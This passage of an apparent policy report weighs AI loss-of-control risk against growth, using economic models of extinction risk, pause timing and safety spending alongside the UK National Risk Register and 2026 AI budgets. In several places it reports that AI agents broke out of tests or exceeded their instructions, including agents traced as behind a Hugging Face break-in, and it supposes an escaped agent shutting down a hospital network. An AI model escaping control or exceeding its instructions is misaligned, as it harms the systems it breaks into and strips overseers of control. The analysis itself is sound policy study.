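The best argument against relying on slow adoption is that it offers little protection from harm that starts inside an AI company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. An AI company can use its own model the day it is ready, without persuading a hospital or redesigning a factory. If AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, that will happen in the few organisations that adopt it fastest.

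Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even a very capable system has to act in the world to do harm, and that good defences can block those actions. They could fairly cite the break-ins of summer 2026, which caused alarm but no catastrophe and which organisations could learn from. But resilience depends on surviving the first failure, and the break-ins involved weaker models than the ones governments are worried about.

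### Acting on low probabilities

People who favour earlier restriction often argue that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction on AI but may never get another chance if it loses control of AI. They conclude that even a small probability of losing control can justify acting. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, Portfolio reports. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and only about 10% of the researchers invited replied.

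The argument depends on how bad the outcome is. In the invented table, restriction beats preparation only if the chance of fast progress is above about 42%, assuming the chances of the other two cases stay in the same ratio. If the result of preparing in the fast case is −1,000 instead of −10, a 0.7% chance of fast progress is enough to favor restriction.

The case for restricting also depends on whether the restriction works, which supporters discuss less often. The table assumes that restricting removes the harm completely. If it removed only a tenth of the loss of 1,000, the chance of fast progress would have to be nearly 7% to justify restricting. Even when the risk of disaster is 10%, a policy has to reduce that risk by enough to outweigh the policy's drawbacks. A restriction in Britain alone would do little about models in California.

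Critics say this kind of reasoning can justify anything. If the loss is set at a million, a chance of one in 136,000 is enough, so whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because every option carries risks that the principle forbids. Restricting AI, for example, could delay medical treatments or give the lead to a less careful developer, and a pessimist could describe either as a catastrophe.

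The charge is right about precaution without limits, and the best answer is to accept some limits. Supporters should be able to explain how the disaster would happen and offer evidence that at least some of the steps are possible. They should apply the same test to the dangers of their own remedy, and prefer measures that a government can easily reverse. An invented story about an enormous loss would fail the first requirement. The fear of losing control of AI has better support, given the summer's escapes and the doubts about safeguards expressed in AISI's letter.

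By that standard, the case for compulsory incident reporting is strong, because it would impose little burden if the danger proved imaginary, and Parliament could repeal it. A permanent ban would need much better evidence. The pause that Lifland and colleagues want, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement, is harder to judge. It is reversible in principle, but its burden grows the longer it lasts, so the case for it is weaker if nobody has decided in advance what evidence would end it.

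## What economic models say about growth and risk

The table comparing waiting, preparing and restricting used invented payoffs. Economists have tried to do better by starting from how much people value income and staying alive. A minister cannot learn from their models how dangerous frontier AI is, but can use them to see which assumptions determine the choice of policy.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

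The best-known model is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines a society that chooses T, the number of years for which it will use an AI technology. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still there is e^(−dT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and any survivors then consume c every year for ever. Society maximises

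e^(−dT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming c, and being dead counts as zero.

Suppose society considers running the technology slightly longer. Consumption would rise at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to wellbeing, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Against that, there is a risk d of losing everything, which is worth u(c). Society should stop when the two are equal:

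g × c × u′(c) = d × u(c)

Dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/d, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose growth (g) is 10% a year, about five times America's usual rate, and the annual risk of extinction (d) is 1%. Society should then continue until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. v then rises by 1 whenever the natural logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year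 this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), about 67%. A society with these preferences should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

If d is 2% instead, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start.

Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", and the model's answer depends heavily on which one is used. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, society should run the technology for T = 1/d − 60 years, where d is the yearly risk, so it should not start if that risk is above about 1.7%. The median 10% risk of disaster in the AI Impacts survey is about 1% a year if spread over ten years, which implies running the technology for roughly 35 years. Spread over five years, it is about 2% a year, which is too high to start. Lower growth can also reverse the answer. At a yearly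 risk of 1%, growth of 5% is not enough to justify starting.

### Diminishing returns and longer lives

Economists use a number, usually written γ, to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. When γ is 1, which is called logarithmic utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more pound. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

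Setting γ to 2 makes Jones's answer far more cautious. If today's consumption is 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should stop at that point, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction.

On this view, even infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing. If it would immediately raise a society's wellbeing from 6 to 7, the society should take the risk only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%. When Jones also accounts for the 2% growth that people would enjoy without AI, the limit falls to about 7%.

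Longer lives have the opposite effect. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does, and they are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away. In a second version of the model, the extinction risk is a single gamble taken when society adopts AI. If AI succeeds, it may halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast returns diminish | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Largest acceptable one-off risk, with 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
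|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the cautious rows, medical benefits make up nearly all of the case for taking a large risk. A minister who wants to justify a dangerous technology by its benefits should therefore talk about deaths from cancer and heart disease before GDP. But the benefit in the last column is a halving of the death rate, far more than faster drug approvals or shorter hospital waiting lists would achieve.

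Jones doubts the logarithmic case, partly because it implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Economists usually use values of γ above 1. If they are right, the 40-year result is mostly an artifact of the convenient logarithmic formula.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Governments may be able to make AI safer even if they cannot stop its development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much protection against that risk is worth.

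American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

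People would pay the full $100,000 only if it removed the whole risk, so the recommended spending also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

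Few finance ministers would spend that much for a third of a percentage point. Jones gets such a high figure because he values everyone's remaining life, which is worth about 180 years of consumption per person. He counts only people alive today, and adding a future generation of the same size raises the recommended share to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the interests of distant generations, because doing so would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

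Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. The best amount is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. For example, if spending in the main case were only a fifth as effective, it would be best to spend nothing.

The best level of spending also depends on the size of the country. In the model, total spending determines how much of the risk disappears, and Jones calibrates the model to the United States, whose economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. If a pound bought the same safety in either country, and Britain paid alone and counted only British lives, its best spending in Jones's main case would be zero, because even the first pound would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending. Spending could still be worthwhile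 if several countries paid together.

### Waiting to learn

Jones treats society as a single user facing a known risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) divide the economy into sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. In their model, society learns about the danger over time.

In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to the technology by then can't go back, and they suffer damage worth between one and five times their output. By Bayes' rule, this probability of disastrous uses falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

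A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds

(chance of a disaster ever) × (yearly arrival rate) × (chance of being stuck) × (value of the permanent loss)

The first three terms initially multiply to 0.5% (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5), but the permanent loss can be very large. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up later as people grow more confident. The same option value that favours reversible policies applies here to a whole economy.

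In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Their formula implies that by year 40, about three-quarters of sectors should have switched at the 2.6% rate, but only three in ten at the 3.8% rate.

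This happens because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities. A better language model, for instance, writes better disinformation. A sector that can't switch back suffers this growing damage forever. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but most of them come so far in the future that a short delay loses little of their value.

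Faster growth justifies slower adoption only in sectors where a disaster would do more damage than the technology's output is worth. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that faster growth justifies faster adoption where the damage would be smaller. It would therefore make sense to adopt AI quickly in warehouse planning and delay it in power stations, even if the software were identical.

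Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy can be profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but regulators would have to know a great deal about every sector. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better safety record.

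Joshua Gans (2024) finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability requires a claimant, a court and a company that can pay, so it is better suited to faulty products than to catastrophes.

There are two reasons not to apply Acemoglu and Lensman's timetable directly to frontier AI. They assume that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn little by waiting and should try the technology early in a few places where mistakes are reversible. The model also covers only adoption, not harm that starts inside an AI company, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

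### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case against waiting to develop AI far more capable than humans, because it might prevent most of the about 170,000 deaths that occur every day. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom's simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without such AI. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which means living for about 1,400 years. If the chance that AI kills everyone at once is x, launching it raises life expectancy when

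(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, making 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure depends on an extraordinary medical forecast, and the calculation is based only on average life expectancy. By the same calculation, a plan certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable if the rest could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years (3% of 1,400). Hardly anyone would accept that plan, so most people must care about something besides average life expectancy. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves the loss of future generations for later work.

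Bostrom's more detailed model gives much more cautious results than the 97% figure suggests. It includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low, but when the risk is higher, the best delay is usually a few years, and longer if people discount the distant future. The best wait is short if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon finished, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

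About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. That percentage gives a rough test for any pause in AI development. Even if AI could have saved everyone who died that year, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Whether a year could achieve that depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models this question. In its scenario, a company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control along the way. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety research first and follow its original path later. Because its computing power quadruples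 every year, a company that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

Gan finds that this plan could cut the risk from 75% to 8% with no more than a year's delay. Customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, but the whole loss would fall in the first two years, and they would probably object. If safety research went as well as Gan assumes in his central case, the company could meet the same limits on monthly risk and delay after seven and a half months of safety work, and customers would lose only 4% over five years. If the research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

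A fall of 67 percentage points easily passes the 0.75-point test. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most alarming, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In the model, a pause can also backfire. It stops new AI models from adding danger, but existing ones stay in use and remain dangerous. If the company does no safety research in the meantime, the pause only adds months of exposure to that danger.

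In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to ask when society should pause. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### What the models leave out

Jones's model treats society as a single decision-maker, but real governments have rivals. Suppose two equal countries can each run the technology, and each adds 1% a year to a risk that would kill everyone in both. Together they face a risk of 2% a year, and with logarithmic utility they should never start. But a government deciding alone, without misjudging the danger or miscalculating, compares its own 10% growth with only the 1% it adds, and runs the technology for 40 years. If both do this, the chance that both countries survive is e^(−0.8), or 45%.

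Gan includes a rival only as a limit on how long the leader can delay. He sets that limit at one year because the AI Futures Project estimates that a follower would need about a year to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader pauses alone, a follower also overtakes it after about 12 months. But that model takes the 12-month catch-up time as an input, so its result does not confirm the estimate Gan uses.

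The models also largely leave out who gets the gains. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, someone who consumes half the average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, but someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. These limits hold only if everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and the poorer person's consumption grew by only 1% a year, that person's limit would fall from 4% to 0.4%. A government that shares the gains widely can therefore justify more risk to its voters than one that doesn't.

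British ministers often say that safety speeds up adoption by building trust, but none of these models includes trust. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest when they write that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse. However, companies in their model consider only the damage they would suffer themselves, so the ministers' claim fails for safeguards that protect only outsiders, as Kyle's argument in Munich does. The claim is plausible for other safeguards, but ministers would need evidence from customers to show how large the effect is.

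### When growth and security conflict

Safety and growth support each other when a safeguard makes each year of use less dangerous. In Jones's logarithmic example, society should refuse a technology with a yearly risk of 2%, but should use it for 40 years if the risk is cut to 1%. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a safeguard that cut the initial chance of disaster from 20% to 10% would justify as much confidence as 16 years of waiting without a disaster.

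However, making AI safer may not reduce the total risk, because people may respond by using it for longer. With γ at 2, halving the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the best period of use from 4.5 to 11 years, and the total risk of extinction rises from 4.4% to 5.3%. Society is better off by its own standards, but a security minister who expected the safeguard to reduce the total risk would be disappointed.

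Growth can also improve security. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stagnation carries no risk. If dangerous technologies already exist, progress may produce defences against them, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. Below some rate of growth, slowing down therefore reduces income and increases total risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explained that faster progress also shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous stage. This helps less if most of the danger comes from the step to a stronger model, because society takes the same steps at any speed.

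Safety and growth conflict when safety requires time or resources that would otherwise produce growth. Gan's company cannot use the same chips to serve customers and to study safety. Delaying a medical system that works can cause deaths, and delaying a frontier model may do so too if Bostrom is even partly right about what it could cure.

A pause always reduces economic growth substantially, unlike better network defences or incident reporting, so its supporters should be able to explain how researchers will use the time.

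## How governments rank AI risks and spend on them

A finance minister who accepts that AI could be dangerous still has to choose between spending on AI risks and spending on flood defences. British officials compare such different risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register. They released the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026, six days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

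### How the register works

Each risk has a lead department, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of specialists with independent chairs then review this work, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The scenario should be the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. In guidance disclosed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked departments for a "challenging yet plausible" version.

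UK officials assign each risk to one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard over five years, but of a malicious act over two, because attackers change their methods quickly.

They judge impact by seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. In the 2023 edition, they scored each from 0 to 5 based on its scope, scale and duration, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. A minor event in that edition meant one to eight deaths or a cost of millions of pounds, while a catastrophic one meant more than 1,000 deaths or a cost of tens of billions, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks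 to national security*.

Officials can then plot a pandemic and a cyberattack on the same chart. In 2026 they rated the impact of a pandemic of an unknown disease as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5% to 25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. The chart is slightly misleading, however, because likelihood is measured over two years for cyberattacks and five for floods. A 10% chance works out to about 5% a year over two years but only about 2% a year over five, so a cyberattack can have the same score as a flood while being two and a half times as likely in any given year.

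A high rank does not guarantee good preparation either. Before Covid-19, the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza. It has since widened its planning to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

### Where AI appears in the register

The 2026 edition contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios, but does not score AI separately. Officials classify AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life, unlike an acute event such as a fire. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science cover 26 chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. Its technology risks include AI, new kinds of cyber threat, growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies, according to BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age*.

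AI affects the main register indirectly. Departments have to show how chronic risks could cause or worsen acute ones, and the guide to the register says that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition has new entries for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Officials gave each a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a moderate impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. (The magazine describes that likelihood as "highly unlikely", while the official guide calls it "High". It is high for a national disaster.)

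Loss of control is less visible. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next risk register would include it. According to Hansard, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the technology department's own AI risk register already did. Burnham broke up that department five months later.

There is a reasonable case for treating AI risks separately. Officials have long records of floods but none of AI escaping human control, so a likelihood band for loss of control would look as reliable as the one for floods but rest on far less evidence. The Government Office for Science instead gives policymakers possible futures to plan for, most recently in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). But officials already use very wide ranges for some risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they put the likelihood of a mass IT outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate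 to catastrophic. They could use similarly wide ranges for an AI agent that escapes and shuts down a hospital network, which would meet the definition of an acute risk because it would be sudden.

They would still have trouble fitting it into their method. In the 2023 edition, they judged malicious risks by the target's vulnerability and the attacker's intent and capability. An escaped agent may be able to break into a network even though no human wanted it to, so it isn't clear what an official should enter under intent. Treating it as an accident would extend the assessment period to five years, and a forecast of AI's abilities that far ahead is of very little use.

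The impact scale also stops at 5, so an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills everyone would get the same score. This hardly matters for storms, but the economic case for spending heavily on AI safety depends almost entirely on the difference between those two outcomes.

### A score that goes out of date

Suppose that in July 2026 officials put the chance of a severe cyberattack over the next two years at 10%. If such attacks then become k times as frequent, and defences stay the same, the chance of at least one over a two-year period becomes

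1 − (1 − 0.10)^k

When k is 2.7, this is 25%, the top of the band. When k is 6, it is 47%.

In the surge Burnham described to MPs, reports of AI-assisted attacks in November were more than six times the average of the previous six months. If severe attacks had risen in the same proportion and stayed at that level, the July score would have been wrong within four months of publication. That is a large assumption, because Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports, as IBTimes UK noted, and most attacks are far less severe than a worst case. But a much smaller rise in severe attacks would also make the score wrong.

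The bands can also hide a large change. If the chance of an attack begins at 5%, attacks can become more than five times as frequent before the likelihood score rises. Once the chance passes 25%, the score cannot rise any further. Officials rated cyberattacks at 5% to 25% with a moderate impact in 2023, and gave the new cyber risks of 2026 the same rating. The danger may have stayed steady or multiplied several times between the two ratings.

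In 2023 officials lengthened the assessment period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed. A longer period makes rare disasters harder to ignore, but it also gives estimates about a fast-changing technology more time to go wrong. Even the two years used for malicious risks is a long time if the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps growing at AISI's later rate, which implies a 34-fold increase over that period. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more attacks, but an attacker's capability is one of the three things officials are supposed to judge.

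Officials could reduce the problem by using a signpost, such as AISI's measure, to trigger a review of a score. They could also publish whether they expect a risk to rise or fall. The National Cyber Security Centre did this in May 2025, when it judged that AI would almost certainly shorten the time attackers take to exploit a software flaw after it is disclosed. A minister can act on such a judgement without knowing whether the chance of a disaster is 10% or 20%.

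### What moves a risk up the list

A risk's rank in the risk register only partly determines how much attention ministers give it. They give more to risks that are severe and immediate, and that have visible victims, an obvious remedy and a department that wants to apply it.

| Risk | What moves it up | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Frequent attacks, known victims, tested defences | Most single attacks do limited damage |
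| Biological misuse | Possible mass deaths, memory of Covid-19 | Weak evidence that AI helps novices |
| Loss of control | Possibly the worst outcome of all, escapes in 2026 | No known deaths, no proven remedy |
| Lost jobs | Affects many voters' incomes | Gradual, and economists disagree about it |
| Harm to children | Identifiable victims, almost no political opposition to action | Falls below the scale of a national emergency |
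| Fraud | Very many victims | Losses fall on one person at a time |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Loss of model access in September, fits growth policy | Expensive and slow to change |

Cyberattack scores well on almost every criterion except severity. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), Jarvis said the NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, over twice as many as the year before. The public had also seen empty shelves at Marks & Spencer after a cyberattack. HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* reports that attackers stole the data of all 6.5 million Co-op members, and that an attack on the medical laboratory company Synnovis contributed to at least one patient's death. These attacks would have justified better defences even without AI, but a minister who can point to past victims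 can more easily get money for a future threat.

The priority given to biological misuse depends much more on severity. The randomised trial of novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, and there is no known AI-made epidemic. But ministers say in the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) that biological risks regularly come top of the National Risk Register. Remedies such as faster vaccine development would also be useful against a natural outbreak, so ministers can fund them without first settling the argument about AI.

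Loss of control has no comparable victims and no ready-made remedy. The summer's incidents made the risk more immediate, and AISI could not treat them as other organisations' failures, because Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that reported agents exceeding their instructions. But a department asking for money needs something to spend it on. It can fund testing and research, but it cannot buy a reliable method of controlling a much more capable system, because none is available.

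The priority a risk gets can depend as much on who is responsible for it as on how dangerous it is. Cyber security has the NCSC, and biosecurity has an existing strategy and several departments with laboratories. For most of 2025, loss of control was the responsibility of a department whose main job was to promote technology. In July that responsibility moved with AISI to the prime minister's taskforce, which should help as long as he remains interested. Job losses are only now getting a specialist body, the AI Economics Institute, which will study the problem but won't be able to do much about it.

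A 2025 official review found that UK government departments usually favoured digital programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often at the expense of long-term resilience and security, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. In 2024, officials classed 28% of the public sector's computer systems as "risky legacy". Replacing them would have been useful under any forecast of AI progress, but departments put it off.

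### What the budgets show

Budgets are useful for checking whether governments fund the priorities they set out in speeches. In October 2026 the UK government set out around £600 million for AI. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists the items, including £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber defence and an extra £120 million for AISI, which together make up about two-thirds of the total. Research on AI's economic effects gets £23 million, or about 4%. Most of the rest goes to British AI companies, chip design and local projects.

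Safety and security get most of the money, but the government's own summary puts them last. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) first mentions opportunities "in every postcode", then home-grown companies, and finally keeping Britain safe.

| Purpose | Sum | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's existing budget | About £60 million | Each year |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | Announced October 2026 |
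| AI biosecurity laboratory, disease surveillance and countermeasures | £165 million | Announced October 2026 |
| National Cyber Shield and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £130 million | Announced October 2026 |
| Government Cyber Action Plan, for public services | £210 million | Published January 2026 |
| Wider cyber resilience, including smaller firms | £90 million | Three years |
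| Public research funding for AI | £1.6 billion | Four years |
| Sovereign AI Unit, for investing in British AI companies | Up to £500 million | Announced by January 2026 |

The growth programmes in the last two rows total about £2.1 billion, roughly three times the £715 million of new security money above them. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some of the research funding will make AI safer. Even so, the research programme alone, described in DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, is worth £400 million a year, nearly seven times AISI's existing budget.

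The UK government also funds computing to support growth. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report describes free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups, and in June 2025 ministers promised about £1 billion to expand such capacity by 2030. Ministers also cite more than £78 billion invested in Britain's AI sector since Labour took office, but that is mostly companies' money and does not belong in a comparison of public spending.

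AISI is well funded by government standards. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends some 60 times as much. Counting other American agencies that study AI risks would narrow the gap. AISI is still tiny compared with the companies it tests. Anthropic's operating expenses last year exceeded $12 billion, about 150 times AISI's yearly budget.

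CNA doesn't say over how many years AISI will spend the extra £120 million, so it is hard to tell how much difference the money will make. Spending it all in one year would triple AISI's budget for that year, while spreading it evenly over four years would raise the annual budget by half.

The AI biosecurity money is a small addition to a large existing programme. The government has separately committed £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres and around £1 billion to pandemic preparedness, Defence Online (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new laboratory up to £200 million more, mainly in credits for using their own models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the laboratory will be an independent non-profit that works first on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments. But up to two-thirds of its initial backing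 will come from companies whose models could add to biological risks, so outsiders have some reason to watch how it treats those companies.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gets more money than its listing as a chronic risk would suggest, because the remedy is to invest in British companies, which ministers want to do anyway. They can present this spending as support for growth or for security, depending on the audience. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the October package adds £120 million to that effort.

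Budgets understate the priority of risks that ministers can tackle by changing the law. In February 2025 the government announced that it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Creating and enforcing a criminal offence takes parliamentary and police time but almost no new dedicated funding. The October list has no item for children or fraud, but this does not show that ministers care less about them than about chip design.

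### What policymakers say they fear

Surveys can reveal priorities that involve no spending, but policymakers are surveyed less often than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Sophia Hatz and colleagues, reports on surveys of American local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. The risks they expected included more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and Republican support for oversight grew over the same period.

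These answers are a poor guide to what a British minister would say in December 2026. Local officials deal with policing and town services, not intelligence briefings, and they answered before any AI agent had broken out of a test. Still, the results suggest that people in government rank AI risks partly by which ones they would have to handle in their own jobs.

### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

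Some critics say that ministers have limited time, and that focusing on extinction leaves less of it for people whom AI is already hurting. In a 2023 editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the journal *Nature* argued that talk of catastrophe also benefits technology companies, because it makes them look powerful and distracts regulators from the harm their products do now.

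The critics can point to AISI, whose remit left out bias after it was renamed. This looks like a present harm being dropped, since biased algorithms can already affect who gets a job or a loan. But when the UK government announced the new name, it said the institute's work would support action on AI-made images of child abuse, which is also a present harm. Ministers were sorting risks by whether they counted as security or crime, and bias counted as neither. Fear of extinction had little to do with the decision to leave out bias, since ministers were playing down such fears at the time.

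In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

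These experiments are good evidence that worrying about one AI risk, such as extinction, does not make people worry less about another, such as fraud. They are weaker evidence about governments, which have limited legislative time and specialist staff. Parliament can pass only so many bills in a year, and a specialist testing models for dangerous biology is not testing them for bias. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of lobbying.

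Spending on present harms can also crowd out spending on catastrophic risks. If departments prefer short-term, predictable returns, they are likely to favor problems that are hurting people this year over a catastrophe that may never happen. The government's spending before 2026 fits this pattern better than it fits the critics' account.

The most specific complaint about the new money comes from Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse. He told SecurityWeek that the National Cyber Shield might help against future AI attacks but does not address the main current threats, because many breaches result from failures of process or configuration that an AI agent would not flag. If he is right, a council or hospital could benefit more from replacing an old computer system and training the staff who use it than from spending the same amount on advanced defences.

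Some measures help with both kinds of risk. A duty to report serious incidents would cover both fraud tools and escaped agents, and staff who can test a model for one danger can often learn to test it for another. Priorities conflict where the remedies differ, as they do for biased hiring software and loss of control. To show that spending on catastrophic risks had displaced work on bias or fraud, critics would need to find bias or fraud programmes that lost staff or money as that spending grew. The October figures can't show this because they list only what ministers added.

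## Making rules for a technology that changes faster than law

AISI could start spending its extra money soon after the October announcement. Binding rules take much longer, as the European Union's AI Act shows.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
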